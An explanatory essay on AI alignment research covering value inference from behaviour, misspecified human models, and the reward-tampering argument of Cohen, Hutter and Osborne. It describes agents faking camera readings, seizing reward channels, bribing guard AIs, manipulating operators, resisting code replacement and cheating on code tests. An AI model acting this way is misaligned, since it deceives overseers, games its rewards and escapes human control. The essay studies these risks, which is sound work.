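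A stronger claim is that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is only a conjecture. One argument for it is that the accepted explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to give the strength of this effect for each product. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, their participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating goals from errors and have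 not found one.

None of these arguments is decisive. An explanation can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If Vera's brain contains something like a wish to win and a flawed search for good moves, the shortest program for her moves may well work the same way, and a degenerate pair would have to include that program and then add a little. The argument also seems to apply to physics. A physicist could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list everything that ever happens. That description would be only slightly longer than the best theory, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

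This objection weakens the conjecture, but it does not resolve the problem of the reversed pair. Even if the correct explanation is the shortest of all, the one in which Vera wants to lose is about as short. A physicist who only wants forecasts can use either of two theories that forecast the same events, but a robot that chooses the wrong one of two equally accurate explanations will help Vera lose.

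### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like that nobody can derive from observation alone. A Bayesian observer needs them in order to begin. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

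and P(p), the prior probability of each planner, has to come from somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the gap between *is* and *ought*. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further assumption. The analogy is imperfect, because what Vera wants may be an ordinary fact about her, even if her moves alone do not reveal it.

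Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to produce any reasonable account of what the person wants. He considers even this version of the problem wide open. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Vera would play exactly as she does and lose the queen. To play better than Vera on her behalf, a machine must identify which parts of her play to discard, so Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

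The same issue separates two reasons for attributing goals to people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat a system as a rational agent to predict what it will do. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with attributing preferences to someone to satisfy them. Every explanation in the table would be adequate for prediction, but only one would make the robot a good adviser.

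Christiano thinks goal inference can still work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks it probably can't work for designing a city or running a company.

### Brains, words and other people's judgements

The theorem concerns behaviour, so an obvious response is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with two particular cards. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's mind as a program, we might find that she estimates her chance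 of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half.

Reading the program would help only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled. In another post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose program is fully known. It presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. The agent might like the first button and be coerced by the switch, like the second and be freed by it, or have its preferences changed by it. Such a simple machine may have no preferences to find. A human brain has far more structure to examine, but someone still has to decide which parts count as the goal and which as the means of pursuing it.

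Vera could say that she wanted to win and didn't see the bishop, but that wouldn't settle the question by itself, because speech is also behaviour and the policy already includes it. The Vera who wants to lose chooses her words as she chooses her moves, so she would say whatever someone who wanted to win would say. The robot can treat her remark as evidence only if it assumes that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. This is a very mild normative assumption, but it is not always safe, since what people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

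Spectators would also agree that taking the pawn was a blunder. People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not get from observation. A robot could learn from these judgements if its designers assumed that most of them were right. The theorem would still hold, but this suggests that the missing assumptions may be ordinary ones that most people already accept.

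It is less clear how many assumptions a robot would need. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader recalled using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich rather than to stab themselves. That alone counts against a reward function that is zero everywhere or has its sign reversed. The reader suggested scoring each pair by how well the planner predicts behaviour and how highly the reward function rates what people do, with a heavy penalty for complicated reward functions. This would count against all the degenerate pairs, including the one with R_π, which is very complicated. Armstrong replied that many other bad candidates lie between the degenerate pairs and the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to specifying the right reward function by hand. Another participant pointed out that if human actions are unknowingly making some disaster more likely, a rule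 that assumes people want what they bring about would imply that they want the disaster.

### Learning people's biases from data

Researchers have tried to learn the planner and the reward together. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans. This could produce better guesses about the reward than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator would. However, replacing an exact planning method with an approximate one that a computer could learn lost far more accuracy than it gained. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

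To infer what a person values, a learner may need to know only the general kind of bias the person has. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. A learner that assumed these people made only random errors inferred their rewards much less accurately. A learner that knew the kind of bias, such as short-sightedness, often did much better, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that a learner that knows a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

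More recent work tries to estimate a wider range of human limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for what people pay attention to, which in Vera's case would be the squares near her queen. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning a task. Earlier methods assumed that a person's policy stays the same. But if Vera takes lessons, the change in her play is a clue that losing queens was never her goal.

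### What a slightly wrong model does

Every practical method must assume a model of the person, and that model will be wrong to some extent. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, whereas psychologists have found that people often violate both assumptions. They think an error-free model will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

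*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors are harmless. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee under any error. A learner that assumes the usual kind of noise will still find a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. Vera doesn't meet this condition. If she takes the pawn 9 times out of 10 and castles otherwise, the learner treats her blind spot as a preference and concludes that taking the pawn is better by λ log 9, or about 2.2 times the noise level λ.

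If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, not only find the best one, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong noise level, which just stretches or shrinks the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related bound for a learner that misjudges how random the demonstrator is. The demonstrator's shortfall from the behaviour the learner expects grows at most with the square of the misjudgement, so a small misjudgement has very little effect.

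Other errors can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are exact opposites. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about where actions lead, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

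The cause is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged at only one discount factor. Suppose a learner believes that Vera's discount factor is 0.95 when it is really 0.949. If the learner gives some state a potential of 10,000, the change does not affect her behaviour at 0.95, but at 0.949 it amounts to a bonus of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 every time Vera enters that state. The bonus grows with the potential.

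Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as harmful. Someone who slightly prefers winning and someone who slightly prefers losing will both play almost at random, so a tiny error in recording their moves could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can rule this out. However, their measure of the distance between rewards ignores how strongly the person cares about the outcome, so it counts this confusion as a total error even when the person has little at stake.

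Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also prove a worst case. When actions vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, such a person is highly contrived and departs from the model only at the exact actions recorded.

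To exclude such cases, they assume that policies are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's choices differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c is a constant that describes how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D therefore halves the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the assumption, but argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

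They also bound D when the model gets the person's discount factor wrong, but the bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.949, the bound is 3.9. A model that picked among the five actions at random would have a D of at most log 5, or about 1.6.

The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over where they moved. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, they recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played. However, the learner's task was easy in that it had to infer only one number (the value of the goal in the grid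 worlds, the position of the landing pad in the game), so it could never infer that the players wanted to crash.

The two groups mainly disagree about which reward functions to allow. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data are enough to identify a single reward function, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because a very small reward function and its opposite are numerically close. They accept that excluding some reward functions in advance, such as those with enormous potentials, might avoid their negative results. But the designer would then have to be sure that the true reward function was still included.

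A learner with a wrong model of the person may give no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose in the way the model assumes, the method still has a well-defined reward function to find, but that function may not be the person's own. In that case, more data would make the learner more confident in the wrong reward function.

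Behaviour also leaves a person's beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's actions reveal its model of the world, and finds that several models can fit the same actions. Vera may not have noticed the bishop, or she may have seen it and wrongly thought it couldn't move. In both cases she wants to win and loses her queen, but a helpful robot would have to tell her something different in each.

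## Whether a reward is the goal or a report about the goal

An agent that receives rewards doesn't have to infer anyone's goal from their behaviour, because each reward directly measures how well it is doing. But every reward arrives through an information channel, such as a wire, and the agent may be unable to tell whether its goal lies in the world at the other end of the channel or in the signal it receives. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent in this position would probably try to seize control of the signal. Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

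### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so we don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. We point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete description of the real world, so it has to learn which actions make the number go up.

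Cohen says that a typed instruction to make the world better would have to affect how the agent's program selects actions. He has seen no convincing proposal for making a program do what the text means, though he doesn't think it impossible. Language models now follow typed instructions, but developers use rewards to train them to do so, which raises the same question about what the rewards stand for.

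Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward equals the number the box displays in the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model. Other proximal models equate the reward with a number later in the channel, such as the one the reading program sends down a wire.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same at every step, so both models give the same probability to every reward. By Bayes' rule,

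P(proximal | record) / P(distal | record) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

A million more rewards would leave this ratio exactly where it started.

The agent could learn more by holding a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, which refutes the distal model. Any test that separates the two models will refute the distal one, because the test must make the number on the box differ from the number the camera reads, and the reward always matches the camera's reading.

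The vacuum robot that dumped out its dirt had a badly written reward function, but Cohen's box shows that the problem remains even with a perfect one. He therefore dislikes the term *specification gaming*, which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. Even a correct reward has to take some physical form, which the agent can interfere with.

However, the test refutes only the claim that the reward received always equals the number on the box. A value learner like Everitt and Hutter's could consider a more careful distal model, in which the goal is the number on the box and the camera reports it correctly unless something blocks the view. This model also predicts a reward of 0.9. An agent that believed it would remove the paper, because the paper stops the reward from being reliable evidence about the goal.

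A standard reinforcement learner has no such reason to remove the paper. Under both the proximal model and the careful distal model, it would collect more reward by writing a 1 on the paper and leaving it there. Cohen's argument therefore applies more clearly to agents that collect the signal than to agents that learn from it and know it may be corrupt.

### The delusion box

Researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about agents that value the signal from the start. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box* between an agent and the world. Every observation passes through the box, which the agent can program to replace any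 observation with another. They compared four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
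| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because the box would hide the world from it |

The reinforcement learner may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it can expect without using the box. Using the box earns at least P per step. Not using it earns at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we assume that the agent gets the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent, and the agent can explore until it is that confident.

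Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original program or a trivial one that always takes the same action. Once the original agent has set its reward to 1, it can lose reward only if its code is replaced, so the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent that values only its own survival. They call these results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of them have complete proofs.

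Their reinforcement learner values the signal by definition. Cohen and colleagues try to show that an agent that starts out uncertain about the distal goal will also come to value the signal.

### Six premises

Cohen and colleagues assume the following about a sufficiently advanced agent.

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it understands the value of information.
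3. It does not start out overwhelmingly confident in the distal model.
4. It can test the models at little cost.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of the signal.
6. It can beat weaker agents, including people, who try to stop it.

An agent that meets the first four conditions will run a test like the one with the paper and adopt the proximal model. If it also meets the last two, it will take control of the channel and keep everyone else away from it.

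### Looking for the source of reward

To support the first premise, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few attempts guessing what earns points and testing those guesses, then use the rest to score as highly as it can. Experience with other games helps, since a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but sometimes the agent will still have to test what earns points.

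Designers could instead look for a good policy by trial and error, which involves no hypothesis. They would alter the policy at random and keep the changes that earn more reward. Cohen answers that to do well across many difficult tasks, a policy would itself have to work out, during each task, what it should be trying to achieve. He accepts that a policy for a narrow task may not need to.

An agent that has hypotheses may still have no reason to test them. Cohen says it shouldn't bother if it considers one of two models a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It should run a test if the two models are comparably plausible, testing takes little effort, and it will be acting for a long time.

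We can see how these factors trade off in an illustrative example with invented numbers. An agent has N steps left. The intended task pays 0.6 per step on either model. Control of the channel pays 1 per step if the proximal model is true. A conclusive test costs the agent one step's reward, and p is its prior probability for the proximal model. Without a test, it does the intended task throughout and earns 0.6N. With a test, it can expect

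(N − 1) × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6) = (N − 1) × (0.6 + 0.4p)

This is greater than 0.6N when N > 1 + 1.5/p. Testing is therefore worthwhile beyond 16 steps if p is 0.1, and beyond about 1,500 steps if p is 0.001. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 1,500 steps in two and a half minutes. The example leaves out the effort and risk of taking control, which would raise both thresholds.

Cohen himself has designed an agent that violates the premise of rational planning. The agent is pessimistic and expects the worst that any reasonably plausible model allows. Designing it took deliberate effort, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do plan rationally. This is a forecast about what developers will build, and they could choose differently.

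### How plausible the proximal model has to be

For some agents, p is tiny. An agent that has only played chess on a computer can explain its rewards by supposing that it gets one for winning. The proximal model would require it to suppose that it is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and issues a reward after judging that the agent has won. That explanation is far more complicated, and the agent could hardly test it through chess moves. Cohen concludes that a rational chess agent would take the distal model for granted.

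One standard way to favour simple models is to halve a model's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. If the proximal model is 10 bits longer than the distal one, its prior is about 0.001, and in the illustrative example testing is worthwhile beyond about 1,500 steps. If it is 30 bits longer, testing is worthwhile only beyond about 1.6 billion steps. So a modest difference in complexity can keep an agent from ever running the test.

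But an agent that must understand computers and cameras to do its work already has them in its model of the world, so it needs to add very little to that model to suppose that the reward is whatever the camera sees. Cohen therefore expects the third premise to hold for agents that act widely in the world, even though it fails for the chess agent.

To teach the agent that tampering doesn't count, one of the interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Suppose the designers mark them by pressing a "this reward does not count" button. The distal model doesn't change, but the proximal model becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed. Each exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and Cohen would like someone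 to find out whether enough of them could make it implausible.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a similar proposal. A person rewards an agent for putting an apricot on a plate. As the agent becomes more capable, it finds easier ways to get the reward, such as making a fake apricot or taking control of the reward button. During early training, an extra signal marks these rewards as fake. The designers later switch the signal off, hoping that the agent has learned to pursue real apricots. According to the article, a realistic trial must eventually let the agent interfere with the extra signal too. Yudkowsky adds that the agent might learn only to avoid its own tampering, and might stop putting apricots on plates if someone else began to interfere with the button.

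A more direct approach is to write the distal goal into the agent. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the hidden states in that model. The utility of a history h is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where q is the agent's model and z is one possible sequence of hidden states. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness although he wasn't observing it. A film on television would give him false observations, but he would know that they belonged to a make-believe world and would not change his view of the real one.

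The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. Hibbard acknowledges that the method cannot work in every environment, and he supports it with two examples rather than a general proof. Everitt and Hutter object that a utility function defined on the state of the world can still endorse self-delusion, because that state includes the condition of the information channel. Such a function could assign the highest utility to any state in which the channel turns every reward into a 1. Hibbard told them that his functions differed in spirit from the ones they had analysed. But a description of happy dogs could still match either the dogs or a picture of them on a screen.

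Cohen takes the words "distal" and "proximal" from the *problem of distal content*, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets point them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. A magnet's position might represent the mud or merely the direction of the local magnetic field, and the evolutionary history of the bacteria is consistent with both interpretations.

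The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that an animal represents a distant thing, rather than nearby signals of it, if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of signals covers everything that could trigger the representation. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes complete when the animal dies and stops learning. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends Dretske with the example of a rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can later learn to detect them by smell. Garson argues that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signals it recruits, so no particular list of signals determines what the rat represents, even at death.

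For artificial agents, this idea suggests reporting the goal through several independent channels and occasionally adding new ones. The proximal model would then have to list every channel, while the distal model would stay short. But if every channel ends in the same place, such as a single cell in the computer's memory, the agent can take its goal to be the value in that cell, and the proximal model no longer needs the list.

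### Cheap tests and short horizons

A test could lose the agent a lot of reward, especially if people notice it and switch the agent off. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent would usually find a harmless test that loses little reward, such as one that uses a sheet of paper. In the illustrative example, with a prior of 0.001, the threshold falls from about 1,500 steps to about 15 if a test loses a hundredth of a step's reward instead of a whole step's.

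The most promising way to make this premise false is to give the agent a short horizon, so that it cares only about its next few rewards. Any test then uses up a larger share of those rewards. In the example, an agent with a horizon of 10 steps and a prior of 0.1 would never run a test that used up a whole step. A short horizon also reduces the value of control, because an agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

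A horizon also has to be implemented physically. If a timer ends the hour, the agent may gain by stopping it, so Cohen says designers should ask how long it would take to break the clock rather than to take over the world. Short horizons also make an agent less useful for long projects.

Cohen proposes combining a short horizon with isolation. An operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer. The agent can only display text to the operator, who replies with rewards, and it values only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It can still learn from all its earlier sessions, because an agent's horizon doesn't limit how much past data it can learn from. The operator eventually leaves with whatever ideas the conversation has produced. The agent has no way to take over the world from inside the room, so this design also makes the fifth premise false.

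The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator to get higher rewards. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent would have no reason to make the operator do anything after leaving. But the operator could carry out a persuasive but mistaken plan and cause harm that the agent had not aimed at.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recover some of the benefits of foresight in *MONA*. They train an agent to choose each step only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent therefore benefits from the overseer's foresight without planning ahead itself. In a summary of *MONA*, the researchers stress that the overseer's approval must not include rewards calculated from how things turned out, since these would train the agent on long-term outcomes again. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement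 learning taught agents multi-step tricks for getting undeserved reward. *MONA* prevented this without anyone having to detect the tricks. But an agent that could fool the overseer in a single step would still gain by doing so.

### Gaining control and keeping it

An agent that has adopted the proximal model could leave the paper in front of the camera, but someone would soon remove it or turn the agent off. The interviewers suggested that the agent might find it easier to change its own memory so that the reward always read 1. Cohen replied that this would keep the reward high only until someone restarted the computer, so to keep it high for a long time, the agent would also have to stop people from intervening.

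The agent would keep finding reasons to acquire more security. Suppose it can raise its chance of getting full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure means getting no reward at all, the improvement adds an expected 900 steps of full reward over a billion steps. People would think the effort excessive, but effort matters to the agent only if it reduces the reward. Cohen says the agent would even want a defence against comets.

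One objection to the fifth premise is that taking over the world is very hard, and large, well-organised groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, but his argument requires only that some sequence of available actions would succeed and that a sufficiently advanced agent could find it. This is false for an agent that can only move chess pieces. When an agent has a wide range of actions, the claim is a judgement about what is possible, and no theorem supports it.

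Cohen doubts that an agent unable to take over would tamper visibly with its reward, because people would then switch it off. If he is right, good behaviour in a moderately capable agent that understands its situation is only weak evidence about how a more capable one would behave, and the prediction is hard to check in advance.

The sixth premise matters because the agent and humanity compete for the same resources. The agent wants energy to protect its signal, and people want some of that energy to grow food. Cohen argues that the agent will probably win this contest if winning is possible, since a much stronger player usually beats a weaker one.

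People could use other AI systems as guards. Cohen replies that if the guards also want control of their rewards, the stronger agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. The interviewers also asked about rewarding one agent for thwarting another. Cohen compares this to two people shooting at the same basket from opposite sides while everyone else hopes the balls will collide above the rim every time. The balance ends as soon as one player gains an advantage.

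Cohen's reply about bribery assumes that the guards satisfy the first four premises. A guard with a short horizon would gain little from a promise of endless reward, and a guard as narrow as the chess agent might not understand the offer. However, guards with these limitations might also be worse at guarding.

One of the interviewers wondered whether the danger comes from the choice between models, since an agent that believed the distal model might also seek power to protect its goal. Cohen accepts that it might, but with the magic box, such an agent would by definition be protecting a good world. If the reward were a person's report of their own satisfaction, an agent with the distal model would have to consider that the person might be very dissatisfied with a takeover.

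### Goals inferred from people's actions

An agent that learns by inverse reinforcement learning faces a similar ambiguity. On the distal model, people choose their actions to bring about good outcomes and avoid harm. But every action in the agent's data also put a record of human behaviour into the agent's machine. On the proximal model, people acted to produce that record. An agent that adopted this model would take control of the machine to make sure that human-like actions kept appearing in the record.

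Cohen says the agent again has an incentive to test the two models, although the test would look somewhat different. He also thinks it more plausible in this case that the agent would consider the proximal model unlikely from the start.

Another reason for optimism is that a test could favour the distal model when the agent is learning a person's goal, provided that the agent has some other way to see the result. With the magic box, the distal model is bound to fail because the reward follows the camera by construction, but a person's goal is a fact about the person. If a household robot covers its camera and later finds that its owner has washed the dishes anyway, that is evidence against the idea that the owner washes dishes in order to be recorded.

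Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does the same. No person has ever taken over the world, so a system that did so would clearly have predicted wrongly. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree, and that imitation is of limited use to anyone who wants a system that outperforms people.

### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

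All of this assumes that the agent pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce such agents. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

Turner's case starts from what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In a simple method called REINFORCE, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers θ after each attempt:

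change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

- R is the reward that followed the action.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s.
- α sets the size of the adjustment.

The reward appears only as a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network has just done, and the network need never receive it as an input. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that the agent must want.

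Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are those for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these updates and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would, because no wish for updates produced the earlier successes, so the training never strengthened one. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about pressing buttons.

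Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects equally. This is goal ambiguity from the trainer's side. The common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward therefore gives no special support to the hypothesis that the agent wants reward, though it doesn't count against it either. Similarly, Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about it.

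Turner also considers theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover a huge reward anywhere, even a drug on the other side of the world. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by design, would seize its reward channel, but he doesn't think that real trained systems resemble it. He also expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as many people have.

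### Cohen's reply and later exchanges

Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward" and returning to the agent that plays unfamiliar games. To succeed, it must observe something it treats as evidence of what it should do, such as the score on the screen. It can also interfere with that observation. Similarly, a chatbot might learn what a user wants from remarks like "perfect, that's great". It could then consider that its goal might be for its microphone to pick up those words.

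Cohen also asks whether an agent could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to, and he accepts that a narrow system could. Turner might say that a chess agent just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it is convinced that reward comes from winning. Cohen regards the two descriptions as equivalent, but he prefers his own because it makes clear that the agent needs an enormous built-in bias in favour of the distal model. Designers can then ask whether their agent has that bias.

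Cohen thinks agents with fixed goals will also be less capable. For example, an agent may have always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen. If the star moves to the left, the agent should try whichever goal seems more likely, reaching the star or going right, and switch if no reward comes. An agent that is certain it should go right cannot adapt, and neither can one that no longer sees its rewards after training.

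Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude way to select for anything, and that it selects only on the basis of lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks before they existed and adjust the agent in advance. This reply works only if developers train agents on imagined situations in which reward and the things that usually accompany it no longer occur together, and if the simulated reward depends on the signal rather than the task.

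The two arguments partly concern different systems. Turner describes a network that acts on goals formed during training, while Cohen describes an agent that is still using a signal to find out what its goal is. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the post was about "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. An agent that plans by predicting the reward from each course of action and picking the highest fits Cohen's description much better. A forum question from October 2024, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern had argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

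Turner recalls challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a talk that cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues. In Turner's view, Bengio had claimed that trained agents maximise reward by default. A commenter suggested that they were talking past each other. Bengio may have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, while Turner meant that the resulting policy need not have reward as its goal.

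Another commenter, Olli Järviniemi, praised Turner's post in a review, withdrew the endorsement and later restored it with a clarification. Järviniemi agrees that agents don't by definition seek reward, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that cheated on the tests for its code. Such cheating is ambiguous too, because a model might do it to get reward or because training had reinforced whatever made the tests pass.

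Turner's account is harder to defend for language models. The rubbish-collecting robot learns to care about rubbish before it has any idea of reward, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner noted in his original post that starting from a language model would change his analysis in ways he had not yet worked out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training, increasingly favoured what they believed the grader would reward over what users or developers wanted.

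## What can be learned when the feedback may be wrong

An agent may care about the state of the world and treat each reward only as a report about it, but the report can still be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out how well any agent can do in this position and which kinds of extra feedback would help.

### True and observed rewards

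Their model is the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a reward function. Everitt and colleagues add a second reward. The *true reward* of a state, between 0 and 1, measures what the designers want. A *corruption function* C_s turns it into the number that the agent receives in state s:

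observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only the observed reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the rest of the house.

The model also covers badly written rewards. An agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, but it lost every race. The observed reward in the lagoon was high, while the true reward was 0.

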